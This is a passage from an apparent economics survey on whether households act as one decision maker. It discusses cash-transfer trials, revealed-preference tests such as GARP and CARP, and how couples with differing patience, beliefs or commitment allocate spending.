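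To test efficiency as well, they needed a second factor. The survey covered every household in each locality, so they could compare the number and wealth of the wife's relatives in the village with those of the husband's, reasoning that nearby relatives strengthen a partner's position. Their sample had 14,464 observations of households with at most two adults, from two rounds of the survey. They divided food into starches, pulses, fruit and vegetables, animal products and other foods.

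At a given level of total spending, both factors changed how families divided their food budget among foods. Total spending has to be held constant because the grant also makes the family richer, and without that control it is not a distribution factor. The effects of the two factors were close enough to proportional that the data did not reject efficiency. In the conditional demands, which hold purchases of another food constant, living in a Progresa locality had no significant effect.

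The main doubt is whether the programme also changed tastes. Progresa required women to attend courses and take their young children to health centres, and a mother who learns about nutrition may want different food. Randomization does not rule this out, because only the families in the programme attended the courses. Attanasio and Lechene argue that the programme left preferences unchanged. Their test gives this argument some support, because there is no particular reason why nutrition lessons should change demand for the five food groups in the same proportions as having rich relatives nearby. The support is weaker if either effect is poorly measured, because many ratios would then fit the data.

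*The Demand for Food of Poor Urban Mexican Households* (Angelucci and Attanasio, 2013) bears on the same doubt, using data from Oportunidades, the programme's urban version. Oportunidades raised the share of the budget spent on food, but the relation between food and total spending did not change in households where the woman already had a lot of bargaining power. If the programme's lessons had changed women's tastes, these households should have changed their purchases too, perhaps more than the others. A transfer that worked by giving women more say would have had little effect in these households, because the women already had a lot of say.

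### Trials that randomize the recipient

Comparing families with and without a programme mixes the effect of who receives the money with the programme's other effects. A cleaner test is to pay every family the same amount on the same terms and choose at random whether the man or the woman receives it. Such trials have had mixed results.

North Macedonia paid poor families whose children attended secondary school, and randomly chose in each municipality whether mothers or fathers received the money. Payments to mothers raised the share of spending that went to food by 4 to 5 percentage points. In Burkina Faso, payments to fathers did more for children's nutrition than payments to mothers, according to an overview of transfer research by IGC (2025). Both results count against income pooling. Together they also count against the common assumption that children always benefit more when women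 receive the money. The theory does not predict the direction of the effect, which depends on what each partner wants.

*Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in over 600 Moroccan communities with a small payment that the government labelled as support for education. School participation rose sharply, but paying mothers instead of fathers made almost no difference. This does not show that the couples act as one person, because if both parents want their children in school, a change in power between them has no effect on schooling, just as Dina's weight has no effect on clothing. The label may also have told both parents what the money was for.

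Other trials gave cash without a label or conditions. Haushofer and Shapiro (2013) randomized whether the husband or the wife in Kenyan households received $300 or $1,100 to spend as they wished. Almås and colleagues point out that the study was too small to determine whether the recipient's sex affected spending. The standard error of the estimated difference in expenditure was about five times the estimate, so a large effect in either direction remained possible.

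Almås and colleagues designed their own trial in rural Chhattisgarh, India, to detect much smaller effects. In 17 villages, they randomly chose one spouse from each household, 266 men and 265 women in all. Each recipient got 150 rupees (about two dollars) after every weekly interview, roughly half of an average household's weekly food spending. The interviews ran for 24 weeks and covered income, saving and purchases of 195 items.

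Total spending, saving, income and the nutritional value of food purchases were about the same whether the man or the woman received the money. Paying the woman raised food's share of spending by an estimated 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to +3 points, which excludes an effect as large as North Macedonia's, although the two programmes differed in many other ways.

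Two other results from the same trial point to a change in power. Households with a female recipient gave women more say in all eight kinds of decision the researchers asked about, from food to agricultural supplies. They were also more likely to buy hair oil, lotion or perfume, which mainly women use. In a given week, 31 per cent of households with a male recipient bought one of these, and a female recipient raised the figure by about 10 percentage points. Purchases of alcohol and tobacco did not change significantly. So income pooling may have failed for a few small purchases while appearing to hold in all the broad categories that most surveys record.

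These two results are less certain than the finding on total spending, because the person who received the money also answered the questions. A woman may remember buying hair oil that her husband never noticed, and even before the first payment, women were more likely than men to report that the wife decides. Almås and colleagues control for each household's earlier answers. This removes a constant difference between men's and women's answers, but not one that grows when the respondent starts to receive money.

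A test may find little or no effect because the partners want the same amounts of the goods in the survey, or because the sample is too small to detect a modest shift. The factor may also fail to change power. If a wife receives a cash payment, for example, her husband can ask for it when she comes home, or give her less of his own pay. IGC reports more encouraging results for payments into accounts that women control. In one recent Indian study, such payments raised the amount and share of nutrients going to mothers and children.

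A transfer can even reduce the power of the person who receives it. El-Enbaby, Gilligan and colleagues (2025), in *Cash transfers, gender norms, and women's control over decision-making in Egypt*, studied a national programme that pays women. They used a cut-off in the programme's rules to separate its effect from other differences between households. The transfers substantially reduced control over household decisions among women without education. If a benefit lowered Dina's weight in the same way, an observer who assumed it had raised her weight would misread the couple's purchases and attribute Emil's tastes to her.

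*Does the recipient matter?* (Abate, 2025) describes a planned trial in rural Ethiopia that will switch payments for public works from the head of the household to the spouse. It will also test the effect of adding budget planning sessions for couples or for groups of women. The trial may help to separate receiving money from controlling it.

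## Testing a finite list of choices without estimating demand

A researcher who estimates demand functions has to choose their form, and a poor choice can make one person's purchases look like those of two people. Revealed preference tests avoid this problem because they apply directly to a list of purchases and the prices the household paid. Researchers can also test each household separately, so that differences in taste between households cannot cause one to fail.

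### One utility function for a list of purchases

Suppose a household buys the bundle q_i at prices p_i on occasion i. At those prices, the bundle it buys on occasion j would have cost p_i·q_j. If p_i·q_i ≥ p_i·q_j, the household could have bought q_j but chose q_i, and economists say that q_i is directly revealed preferred to q_j. If q_i is directly revealed preferred to q_k, and q_k to q_j, then q_i is revealed preferred to q_j, and the same goes for longer chains.

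The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictory chains of choices. If q_i is revealed preferred to q_j, then q_j must not cost more than q_i at the prices of occasion j. Otherwise the household could have bought q_i, which is at least as good, for less on that occasion.

Carol, who lives alone, passes the test. When every price is 1 and she has 120 to spend, she buys 30 units of food, 30 of wine and 60 of heating. When the price of food doubles, she buys 15, 30 and 60. Her later bundle would have cost 105 at the old prices, so her earlier bundle is revealed preferred to it. But the earlier bundle costs 150 at the new prices, more than her 120, so her choices do not conflict.

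Sidney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function exactly when it satisfies GARP, and Hal Varian gave the result its usual form in 1982. The function can always be continuous, increasing and concave. To construct it, the observer looks for a utility level U_i and a positive value of money λ_i for each occasion, such that every pair of occasions satisfies

U_i − U_j ≤ λ_j p_j·(q_i − q_j)

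The right-hand side is how much more q_i costs than q_j at the prices of occasion j, converted into utility. For Carol, we can set λ to 1 on both occasions. Her earlier bundle costs 30 more than the later one at the new prices and 15 more at the old prices, so its utility must be higher by between 15 and 30. If the levels are 20 and 0, one utility function that fits is the smaller of f + w + h − 100 and 2f + w + h − 120. Spending 120 can't raise this function above 20 at the old prices, which are all 1, or above 0 at the new prices. Her purchases reach these levels, so both are optimal. Carol's logarithmic utility is a different function that also fits, and two purchases are too few to tell them apart.

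A group with fixed weights maximizes one household utility function, so its purchases satisfy GARP. Purchases that violate GARP therefore rule out fixed weights and every other fixed welfare function. Satisfying GARP does not show that one person made the choices, because any list of purchases that fits a single consumer also fits a couple who split every bundle equally. Each person's half satisfies GARP whenever the total does.

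### What efficiency requires of two people

If the weights can change, no single set of preferences has to explain every purchase. But efficiency still limits what the couple can choose, and Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007) turned that limit into a test in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*. If the couple could have afforded another bundle, at least one partner must prefer the one they chose. Otherwise, they could have bought the other bundle without making either partner worse off.

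A partner's preference between two bundles here means a preference between what happened on the two occasions, including how the couple divided the goods. The observer doesn't know these preferences and has to ask whether any assignment of them to the partners would be consistent with efficiency. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, list six rules that the assignment must satisfy:

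1. If the couple bought i when it could have afforded j, at least one partner prefers i to j.
2. Each partner's preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers i to j and j to k also prefers i to k.
3. If the couple bought i when it could have afforded j, and one partner prefers j, the other prefers i.
4. If the couple bought i when it could have afforded j and k together, and one partner prefers j to i, the other prefers i to k.
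5. If one partner prefers j to i and the other prefers k to i, then i did not cost more than j and k together at the prices of occasion i.
6. If both partners prefer j to i, then i did not cost more than j at those prices.

These rules are called the collective axiom of revealed preference, or CARP. The observer can apply them without knowing which goods the partners share, but they assume that more of any good never makes either partner worse off, even if the other partner consumes it.

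### Three purchases that no efficient couple would make

Iris and Jon spend 44 a month on food, clothing and travel. Each month a different good costs 5 per unit and the other two cost 1. They buy 8 units of the expensive good and 2 of each of the others.

| Month | Prices of food, clothing and travel | Purchases | Spending | Cost of either other month's purchases | Cost of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
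| January | (5, 1, 1) | (8, 2, 2) | 44 | 20 | 40 |
| February | (1, 5, 1) | (2, 8, 2) | 44 | 20 | 40 |
| March | (1, 1, 5) | (2, 2, 8) | 44 | 20 | 40 |

Any two of these months violate GARP, so no single utility function fits the choices in both. In January the couple could have bought its February goods for 20, and in February it could have bought its January goods for 20.

However, an efficient couple whose balance of power shifts could have made these choices. Suppose all the goods are private and Iris gets 70 per cent of everything in January and 30 per cent in February. Her February goods cost 13.2, while her January goods would have cost 14 at February prices, so she could not have afforded them again with her share. Her purchases therefore satisfy GARP and, by symmetry, so do Jon's.

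No efficient couple could have made the purchases in all three months. If both partners had been at least as well off in January as in February, their February choice would have been inefficient, because they could have bought their January purchases in February for 20 and had another 24 to spend. The same argument applies to every other pair of months, so if the couple were efficient, Iris would be better off in one month of each pair and Jon in the other. They would therefore have to rank the three months in opposite orders.

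Suppose Iris was best off in January and worst off in March, and Jon the reverse. In February they spent 44, but they could have bought their January and March purchases together for 40. Iris would then have had everything she had in January, and Jon everything he had in March. Both would have been better off than they were in February, so February's choice was inefficient. The same figures apply if another month ranks in the middle for both.

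This argument assumes there are no harmful spillovers. If one of the goods were tobacco and Jon's smoking bothered Iris, combining two months' purchases into one would give her more smoke as well as more food. She might then prefer the month they actually had, and the test could reject an efficient couple. The rank test allows for such spillovers.

The three goods and three purchases in the table are the fewest that can reject efficiency for a couple. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *Supplement to “The Collective Model of Household Consumption”*, prove that rejecting efficiency for a group of M members takes at least M + 1 goods and M + 1 observations. Fewer are not enough because each member might care about a different good and consume all of it, or a different member might have decided each purchase. It also follows that three people could have made Iris and Jon's purchases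 efficiently.

The test can reject larger groups too. Suppose a group buys six goods on six occasions, and each time a different good costs 14 and the others cost 1. Each time, the group buys 10 units of the expensive good and one of each of the others, spending 145. At that occasion's prices, the purchases from the other five occasions would together have cost 140, so no efficient group of five could have made these choices.

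Three goods are too few for the rank test, but Iris and Jon also break the restriction on the signs of price responses. They always buy the most of whichever good is most expensive, so they respond in the wrong direction to both independent kinds of price change.

### Conditions that settle the question and conditions that may not

A couple that breaks the rules of CARP is not efficient, at least under the assumption about spillovers. But a couple that satisfies them might still be inefficient, because the rules use only total purchases and do not check whether suitable individual utilities exist.

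Any list of choices that meets a sufficient condition fits some efficient couple. Cherchye and colleagues test one such condition by dividing the occasions into two sets and checking whether each set satisfies GARP on its own. If both do, one partner could have received everything on the occasions in one set and the other partner everything on the rest. Cherchye and colleagues call this situation-dependent dictatorship, and they show that it doesn't require either partner's weight to be zero, because a partner with a small positive weight may also end up with nothing.

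A list can satisfy the necessary condition and fail the sufficient one. If the expensive good in Iris and Jon's example costs 3 instead of 5 and their purchases stay the same, they spend 28 each month, and either other month's purchases would have cost 16. Any two months still violate GARP, so any division of the three months between two dictators gives one of them two months that conflict. But the other two months' purchases now cost 32 together, more than the couple spends, so the argument against efficiency no longer works.

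An efficient couple could have made these purchases. Suppose Iris gets 90 per cent of everything in January, half in February and 10 per cent in March. In February she spends 14, and her January goods would have cost 14.4, so she couldn't afford them. In March she has 2.8 to spend, far less than either earlier bundle would cost. Her purchases satisfy GARP, and by symmetry so do Jon's. The couple fails the dictatorship test only because that test allows a narrow set of divisions.

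### Searching for a division that works

Checking GARP is quick even for long lists. A computer records which bundles were affordable on which occasions, completes the chains and looks for contradictions. CARP is much harder to check because the observer doesn't know whose preference each choice reflects. Whenever the household chose one bundle over another it could afford, Iris may prefer the chosen bundle, Jon may, or both may. For T observations this gives up to 3 to the power T² combinations, which is more than 10³⁰ for eight observations. The dictatorship test has at most 2 to the power T divisions to try, or 256 for eight observations.

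Even 2 to the power T soon becomes too many cases to check. If each occasion is a point, with an arrow to every occasion whose bundle was affordable, the dictatorship test amounts to splitting the points into two sets with no contradictory cycle in either. Splitting a network into two cycle-free parts is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large network. Many real lists are easier, because observations that take no part in a GARP violation can't cause a CARP violation either. Cherchye and colleagues remove these observations before searching.

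Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2011), in *The Revealed Preference Approach to Collective Consumption Behaviour*, instead use integer programming, a standard method for problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For private goods, let a_i be Iris's unknown part of the purchases on occasion i. A variable x_ij is 1 if a_i is revealed preferred to a_j and 0 otherwise. With C larger than any of the household's budgets, her conditions are

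p_i·(a_i − a_j) < C x_ij

x_ij + x_jk ≤ 1 + x_ik

p_j·(a_j − a_i) ≤ C(1 − x_ij)

The top line sets x_ij to 1 whenever she could have afforded a_j, the middle line makes the preference transitive, and the bottom line rules out contradictions. Jon's conditions have the same form, and his part is the rest of the household's purchases. The program either finds a division that satisfies GARP for both partners or shows that none exists.

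For a public good, the observer knows how much each partner consumes, because both consume the whole amount, but not how much each would be willing to pay for it. The test therefore gives each partner an unknown personal price, and the two personal prices must add up to the market price. For private goods, the prices are known and each partner's quantities are unknown. In both cases the conditions multiply a known number by an unknown one, so they remain linear. If the observer doesn't know which goods are public, or if the partners care about each other's private consumption, the quantities and the personal prices are both unknown, and the conditions are no longer linear because they multiply the two together.

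In *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children*, Gauthier (2024) has to handle such products of unknowns when he allows for errors in the data and for the unobserved welfare of a couple's children. His method must explore the whole range of values that fit the model, not just find one set. He varies one block of unknowns at a time and holds the others fixed, which makes each step linear.

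### Russian couples and random shoppers

Cherchye and colleagues were the first to run this kind of test on real purchases for a model that allows shared goods and partners who care about each other's consumption. They used eight rounds of the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey between 1994 and 2003, with 21 groups of goods, from bread and eggs to clothing and rent. The sample was 108 people living alone and 148 couples without children. Everyone had a job, which reduced the risk that changes in working hours would affect what people bought.

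All 108 singles satisfied GARP, but 31 of the 148 couples, or 21 per cent, did not. Every couple passed both CARP and the dictatorship test, so efficient couples could have made all of these purchases.

A pass means little if almost any behaviour would pass. Researchers therefore measure a test's power, usually by how often it rejects a household that spends its whole budget at random. Cherchye and colleagues simulated such households 1,000 times, using the real couples' prices and budgets. The survey recorded only one week's consumption per round, and many couples reported buying none of some goods, so each simulated household left out each good about as often as its real counterpart did.

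They also tested versions of the model that limit how unequal the partners' shares can be. In each version, one partner gets a given share of every bundle on some occasions and the remaining share on the others. The test is equivalent to GARP when the given share is 50 per cent, and it becomes the dictatorship test when that share is zero.

| Smaller share of the budget | Real couples that failed, out of 148 | Random households that failed | Random samples with at least one failure |
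|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 12.63% | 100% |
| 49.5% | 19 | 11.74% | 100% |
| 47% | 5 | 5.89% | 100% |
| 45% | 1 | 4.05% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 0 | 2.15% | 96.3% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.77% | 68.8% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.05% | 7.5% |

Cherchye and colleagues give most weight to the right-hand column because they reject a model if even one household fails it. By that standard, the version in which each partner always gets at least 40 per cent does well. All the real couples passed, while 96 per cent of random samples contained at least one failure, which is good evidence that the couples did not shop at random.

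It is much weaker evidence that they were efficient. Efficiency alone doesn't limit how unequal the shares can be, so the relevant row is the one for the dictatorship test. In that row, 92.5 per cent of random samples pass without a single failure. CARP can't reject more often than the dictatorship test, because every list that passes that test also satisfies CARP.

The test could have rejected efficiency for only ten of the 148 couples. Screening left no observations to test for the 117 couples that satisfied GARP. Of the other 31 couples, 21 had only two observations left, and two are never enough to reject efficiency for a couple.

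Cherchye and colleagues increase the test's power by allowing the shares to change only when a couple's purchases would otherwise violate GARP. For instance, seven couples made purchases that were consistent across the first two rounds but not with the third, so their shares could change once, between the second and third rounds. Every couple still passed the dictatorship version, and 10.43 per cent of random households now failed it. But for the 117 couples that had already satisfied GARP, this version allows no change in the shares, so it only repeats the GARP test. Those couples account for most of the added power, and they were bound to pass because the researchers used the couples' own purchases to decide that their shares never changed.

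The rejection of a single utility function is more informative. If the GARP test is about as powerful for singles as for couples, around 14 of the 108 singles would have failed had they bought at random, but none did. The real couples failed 31 times, compared with an expected 19 for random households. Some shopping patterns therefore violate GARP more often than random shopping does, and a test's power against random shopping may differ from its power against a particular kind of inefficiency.

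Many of the couples' violations were also slight. Twelve of the 31 disappear if the partners' shares can alternate between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent. A small shift in power could explain them, but so could small errors in the recorded prices or quantities.

### Whether singles can stand in for partners

Cherchye and colleagues interpret the couples' failures as shifts in power partly because the singles passed. If singles' tastes stayed the same over the eight rounds, the tastes of people in couples probably did too. Other researchers make the stronger assumption that partners have the same preferences as comparable singles.

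Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tests the stronger assumption without observing anyone marry or divorce. He combines each couple with a single man and a single woman and checks whether the couple's purchases would still satisfy CARP if its partners had the singles' preferences. For example, suppose the single man's purchases show that he prefers what he bought in 2010 to what he bought in 2009, and the single woman's show that she prefers what she bought in 2012 to what she bought in 2009. If the couple could have afforded its 2010 and 2012 purchases together in 2009, a couple with those preferences would not have chosen its 2009 purchases.

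With three goods and three years, Hubner can sort households into a manageable number of types. Each single person has six comparisons of whether one year's bundle was affordable in another year, which gives 2⁶ = 64 types. Couples have three more comparisons, between each year's spending and the combined cost of the other two years' bundles, which gives 2⁹ = 512 types. Of the roughly 2.1 million combinations of a couple, a single man and a single woman, 475,136 include a couple whose purchases satisfy CARP. Only 2,996 remain when the singles must also satisfy GARP and the couple's purchases must fit the singles' preferences. Hubner tests whether some mixture of these 2,996 combinations could produce the observed frequencies of each type among couples, single men and single women.

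The test clearly rejects the assumption in the Dutch panel of 605 couples and 463 singles. The p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the assumption were true, rounds to zero. The test also rejects the assumption in four of six groups defined by age and education, so differences in those characteristics do not fully explain the result.

The Russian and Spanish evidence is less decisive than Hubner suggests when he describes the rejections as consistent across the three panels. Using Russian purchases of dairy products, bread and meat, he rejects the assumption at the 5 per cent level for only two of ten combinations of years, but in seven of nine tests when he compares people of similar ages. Four of the ten Spanish p-values are clearly below 5 per cent, but those samples contain between 4 and 15 singles, and Hubner warns that the test may reject because some types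 of single person are missing by chance. Results are also mixed when he allows for shared goods or for households choosing how much to spend on the goods in the test.

A rejection doesn't mean that living together changes people's tastes. People with certain tastes may be more likely to find a partner or stay with one, so the two groups could differ even if nobody's tastes change.

Like the Canadian comparison, the Russian comparison of GARP failures allows partners and singles to want different things, but it requires their tastes to be equally steady over time. Hubner's results do not contradict this requirement, because he assumes that everyone's tastes stay the same over the years he compares. But they make it harder to take for granted, because if partnered people and singles want different things, one group's tastes may also change more often than the other's.

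In the Dutch panel, 83 of the 463 singles (18 per cent) violated GARP, although no second person shared their decisions. A couple's violation is therefore evidence of a second decision maker only to the extent that singles violate GARP less often when they face similar prices and their purchases are recorded in the same way.

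## Checking choices over time and under uncertainty

The GARP test checks whether one unchanging utility function fits what a household buys in different years. But households also save and borrow, so each year's purchases are part of a longer plan, which has to allow for events that nobody can foresee. The equivalence with a single consumer extends to such plans if we treat food this year and food next year as different goods, and likewise food after a dry summer and food after a wet one. If the weights on the members' utilities from the whole plan are fixed, the household chooses the plan that some single maximizer would choose.

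This maximizer may be unusual, though. Economists normally assume that a person discounts the future at a constant rate and holds one set of beliefs, but a couple with fixed weights may not fit either assumption.

### Partners who differ in patience

Kate and Leo share everything they consume, and both get the same utility from a given year's consumption. They differ only in patience. A person's discount factor is the value today of a unit of utility one year from now. Kate's is 0.9 and Leo's is 0.5, so a unit of utility two years away is worth 0.81 to her and 0.25 to him.

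With equal weights, the couple values each year's utility at the average of Kate's and Leo's valuations. Utility counts for 1 today, 0.7 next year, 0.53 in two years and 0.427 in three. The couple's discount factor from one year to the next rises from 0.70 to 0.76 and then to 0.81. Leo hardly cares about distant years, so Kate's preference dominates when the couple compares two of them. The further ahead they look, the closer their yearly factor gets to her 0.9.

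This can show in the couple's spending. Suppose prices never change, savings earn a third in interest every year, and each year's utility is the logarithm of consumption. Each year, Kate alone would increase her spending by 20 per cent, and Leo alone would cut his by a third. If the couple spends 100 in the first year, its best plan is to spend about 93, 94 and 101 in the next three. At a constant interest rate, a person with a constant discount factor who values extra consumption less the more they already have would never plan to cut spending and then raise it.

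*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011; final version published 2015) shows that this pattern is general. Whenever people with different discount factors share consumption and maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, the group is more impatient about the near future than about the distant future. If the members' factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values utility in t years at 1/(1 + t) of utility today. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe one person's lack of self-control.

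One person could also discount as Kate and Leo do. Suppose Mona values every year of her life equally but doesn't know how healthy she is. She thinks her chance of surviving each year is either 0.9 or 0.5, and considers the two equally likely. Her chances of being alive in one, two and three years are then 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427, so she plans exactly as the couple does. Jackson and Yariv credit Sozou with showing, in 1998, that this kind of uncertainty can produce hyperbolic discounting. A rising discount factor is therefore evidence against constant discounting, but not against the choices being made by one person.

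If partners also have private goods and different tastes, differences in patience can look like a change in power. With logarithmic utility and equal weights, Leo would get 50 per cent of the private spending in the first year, then 36, 24 and 15 per cent, so the couple's purchases would shift towards what Kate likes. These purchases might violate GARP even though the couple never changed the weights in its plan.

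Conversely, a change in the weights can exactly cancel a difference in patience, as Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) point out in *Consume now or later?*. If Leo's weight relative to Kate's rose by a factor of 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5) every year, the couple would behave as if both partners had Kate's discount factor and equal, constant weights. Adams and colleagues consider this a theoretical curiosity and set it aside because it would take a remarkable coincidence.

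### Keeping the plan or remaking it

Suppose Kate and Leo can take a holiday worth 10 units of utility in two years or one worth 13.5 in three years. Today, the earlier holiday is worth 5.3 and the later one about 5.8, so they plan to wait for the later one. After two years, if they again give equal weight to Kate's and Leo's utility from that moment on, the later holiday is worth only 0.7 × 13.5 = 9.45, less than the 10 they can have immediately, so they take the earlier one.

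Kate has always wanted to wait, and Leo has always wanted the earlier holiday. The couple's preference reversed because they reset Leo's weight relative to Kate's, ignoring the discounting since they made their plan. To keep to the plan, they have to carry that discounting forward, so after two years the weights on Kate's and Leo's utility from then on must be in the ratio 0.81 to 0.25.

| After two years, the couple | Kate's and Leo's weights from then on | Discount factor for the following year | Choice |
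|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its first plan | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.81 | Waits for the better holiday |
| Weights both equally again | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.70 | Leaves at once |

So a couple whose weights look constant each year when it reconsiders abandons its plans. A couple that sticks to its plan has constant weights on the partners' utility over the whole period, but its weights on their remaining utility shift towards the more patient partner. Mona behaves like the couple that keeps its plan. If she is alive after two years, the odds that her yearly chance of survival is 0.9 rather than 0.5 are also 0.81 to 0.25, so she concludes that she is probably healthy.

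The distinction matters for how we read Jackson and Yariv's best-known result. They prove that if members' discount factors differ, a group that respects unanimous preferences can be "time consistent" only by following one member's preferences. In their definition, a time-consistent group never changes its ranking of two options when both move into the future by the same amount of time. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, point out that this is not the same as sticking to a plan. They separate three properties:

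- Stationarity: judged from today, postponing two options equally does not change which is better.
- Time consistency: a plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out.
- Time invariance: the group ranks possible futures in the same way at whatever date it considers them.

Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. Kate and Leo's joint choices cannot be stationary unless one of them dictates, so they must give up consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv implicitly assume invariance, which is why their groups are inconsistent. This explanation seems right, and it means the theorem rules out constant discounting for a mixed group but does not show that such a group must break its plans.

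The same confusion affects the laboratory evidence. Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose payments on behalf of others who discounted the future at different rates. About three quarters of the choosers were more impatient about immediate payments than about later ones. Such a chooser might pick 105 now over 160 in the next period, but reverse the choice when both payments came one period later. Fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense. Millner and Heal object that nobody had to choose again after time had passed. The experiment is strong evidence against stationarity, but it can't show whether these people would have kept to a plan.

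Millner and Heal expect a group with fixed membership to take account of what its members have already enjoyed, because most people would find it unfair not to. In their example, twins split an inheritance at the age of 60, and after ten years the impatient twin has spent most of her half. A planner who started afresh would take money from the careful twin to make their holdings equal again. Millner and Heal think this kind of replanning is more likely when the decision passes from one generation to the next, because earlier generations are no longer there to object.

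### Partners who disagree about what will happen

Beliefs work in a similar way, with evidence taking the place of time. Nora and Omar have a farm and will have 100 to spend after the summer whatever the weather. Nora thinks the probability of a dry summer is 0.8, and Omar thinks it is 0.2. Each knows what the other believes, and neither is persuaded. With equal weights, their plan maximizes

½ (0.8 × Nora's utility if dry + 0.2 × her utility if wet) + ½ (0.2 × Omar's utility if dry + 0.8 × his utility if wet)

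If the summer is dry, only the terms for a dry summer still matter. In those terms, Nora's utility has a coefficient of 0.4 and Omar's has 0.1, so the efficient plan now weights them 4 to 1. After a wet summer, it weights them 1 to 4. If both have logarithmic utility, Nora gets 80 of the 100 when it is dry and 20 when it is wet, and Omar gets the rest. This is in effect a bet that both of them like, because each, given their own beliefs, considers it as good as getting 61 for certain. Splitting the money equally in both cases would give each of them only 50.

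In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) derived the general rule for a machine that makes a series of decisions on behalf of several people, its principals. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) also derived it for this kind of machine. At each step, an efficient machine multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal would have given to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. It also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for them. If Nora and Omar expected each summer to be independent of the last, two dry summers in a row would bring the weights to 16 to 1. The rule favours whoever predicted better, even if that person was just lucky. When the principals have the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal and the relative weights stay constant, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

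Critch illustrates the rule with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them expects 27. A robot that gives them equal weights after seeing the colour will always cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. If its weights are unequal enough, it will give the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. Critch proves that under any weights that ignore the colour, at least one of them expects less than 27.

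The rule applies only to disagreements that remain after discussion. Critch assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. If Omar knew that Nora had seen a reliable weather forecast, he should change his prediction instead of betting against hers.

An observer who assumes that Nora and Omar share one belief will see their priorities shift after every summer. If Nora likes cold drinks and Omar likes books, they buy more drinks and fewer books after a dry summer than after a wet one, even though prices and total spending are the same. This is in a sense a change in power, but both partners agreed to it in advance.

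A single person might do the same. If we divide the coefficients for both dry and wet summers by one half, the couple's objective is the expected utility of a single maximizer who thinks the two kinds of summer equally likely. Her utility is 0.8 times Nora's plus 0.2 times Omar's when it is dry, and the weights are swapped when it is wet. Someone could reasonably want more cold drinks in a dry summer. We could also give her any other probability of a dry summer between 0 and 1 and rescale her utilities to match, because her choices depend only on each kind of summer's probability multiplied by her utility in it. To reject a single maximizer here, an observer would have to know that the weather can't affect a person's tastes.

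Critch describes another single agent who would make the same choices but does not know which of two worlds it is in. In one, Nora's beliefs are correct and her utility is the right one to maximize, and in the other, this is true of Omar's beliefs and utility. The agent starts with equal probabilities for both worlds and updates in the ordinary way, so after a dry summer it gives Nora's world a probability of 0.8. Critch suggests that someone with such preferences might feel that they were discovering from the evidence what they ought to want.

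### When partners can renegotiate

These plans give some members a reason to back out later. By the fourth year, Leo would receive only 15 per cent of the couple's private spending. After a dry summer, Omar would have 20 and Nora 80. Adams and colleagues note that an impatient partner whose share keeps falling has an incentive to demand a new deal or threaten to leave. Whether the couple behaves like one maximizer of whole plans therefore depends on how firmly the original agreement binds its members.

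In *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023) distinguish three levels of commitment. Under full commitment, partners choose the weights once, and later news never changes them. Under limited commitment, they keep the weights until one of them would be better off leaving. They then raise that person's weight just enough to make staying worthwhile, and keep the new weights until someone again has a reason to leave. With no commitment, they bargain afresh in each period, regardless of the past.

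Dina and Emil show how these differ. They start with equal weights and have 100 to spend every year at unit prices. With equal weights they buy 40 units of food, and they buy 0.4 units more for each percentage point Dina's weight rises. In the second year her prospects outside the marriage improve slightly. In the third year they improve so much that she would leave unless she received 60 per cent of the spending from then on. In the fourth year they return to normal. Suppose bargaining afresh each year would give her weights of 0.50, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.50.

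| Year | Dina's prospects if she left | Food bought under full commitment | Under limited commitment | With no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | Slightly better | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| 3 | Much better | 40 | 44 | 46 |
| 4 | Normal again | 40 | 44 | 40 |

Only the couple with full commitment acts as one maximizer with a fixed plan. Its weights may depend on what the partners expected when they married, but not on how things turned out. The division of spending therefore doesn't depend on who earned the money, which insures each partner against bad luck in his or her own career. Renegotiation weakens this insurance. All three couples still choose efficiently within each year, given that year's spending and weights, so a test based only on how they spend a given year's budget can't show that two of them don't share risk fully.

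Full commitment is a strong assumption, and Theloudis and colleagues doubt it is realistic because there are few, if any, legal ways to enforce such an agreement. But limited commitment also requires a lot of restraint. In the second year, Dina could get a better deal by bargaining again, and she doesn't try.

### Looking for broken commitments

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, developed a test of full commitment and applied it to the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which records what American households buy. The test uses Euler equations, which describe how a household that plans ahead divides its spending between one period and the next. Mazzocco showed that the equations for a couple with full commitment are a special case of those for a couple without it, and he found strong evidence against the extra restrictions that commitment imposes. He concluded that a policy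 can change a household's behavior by changing its members' power, even after they marry.

The result depends on several approximations. In an earlier version of *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2012) object that Mazzocco simplified the equations by taking logarithms, which biased estimates of preferences when Christopher Carroll tried it on simulated data in 2001. They also point out that the test requires data on every relevant distribution factor, and surveys record few of them.

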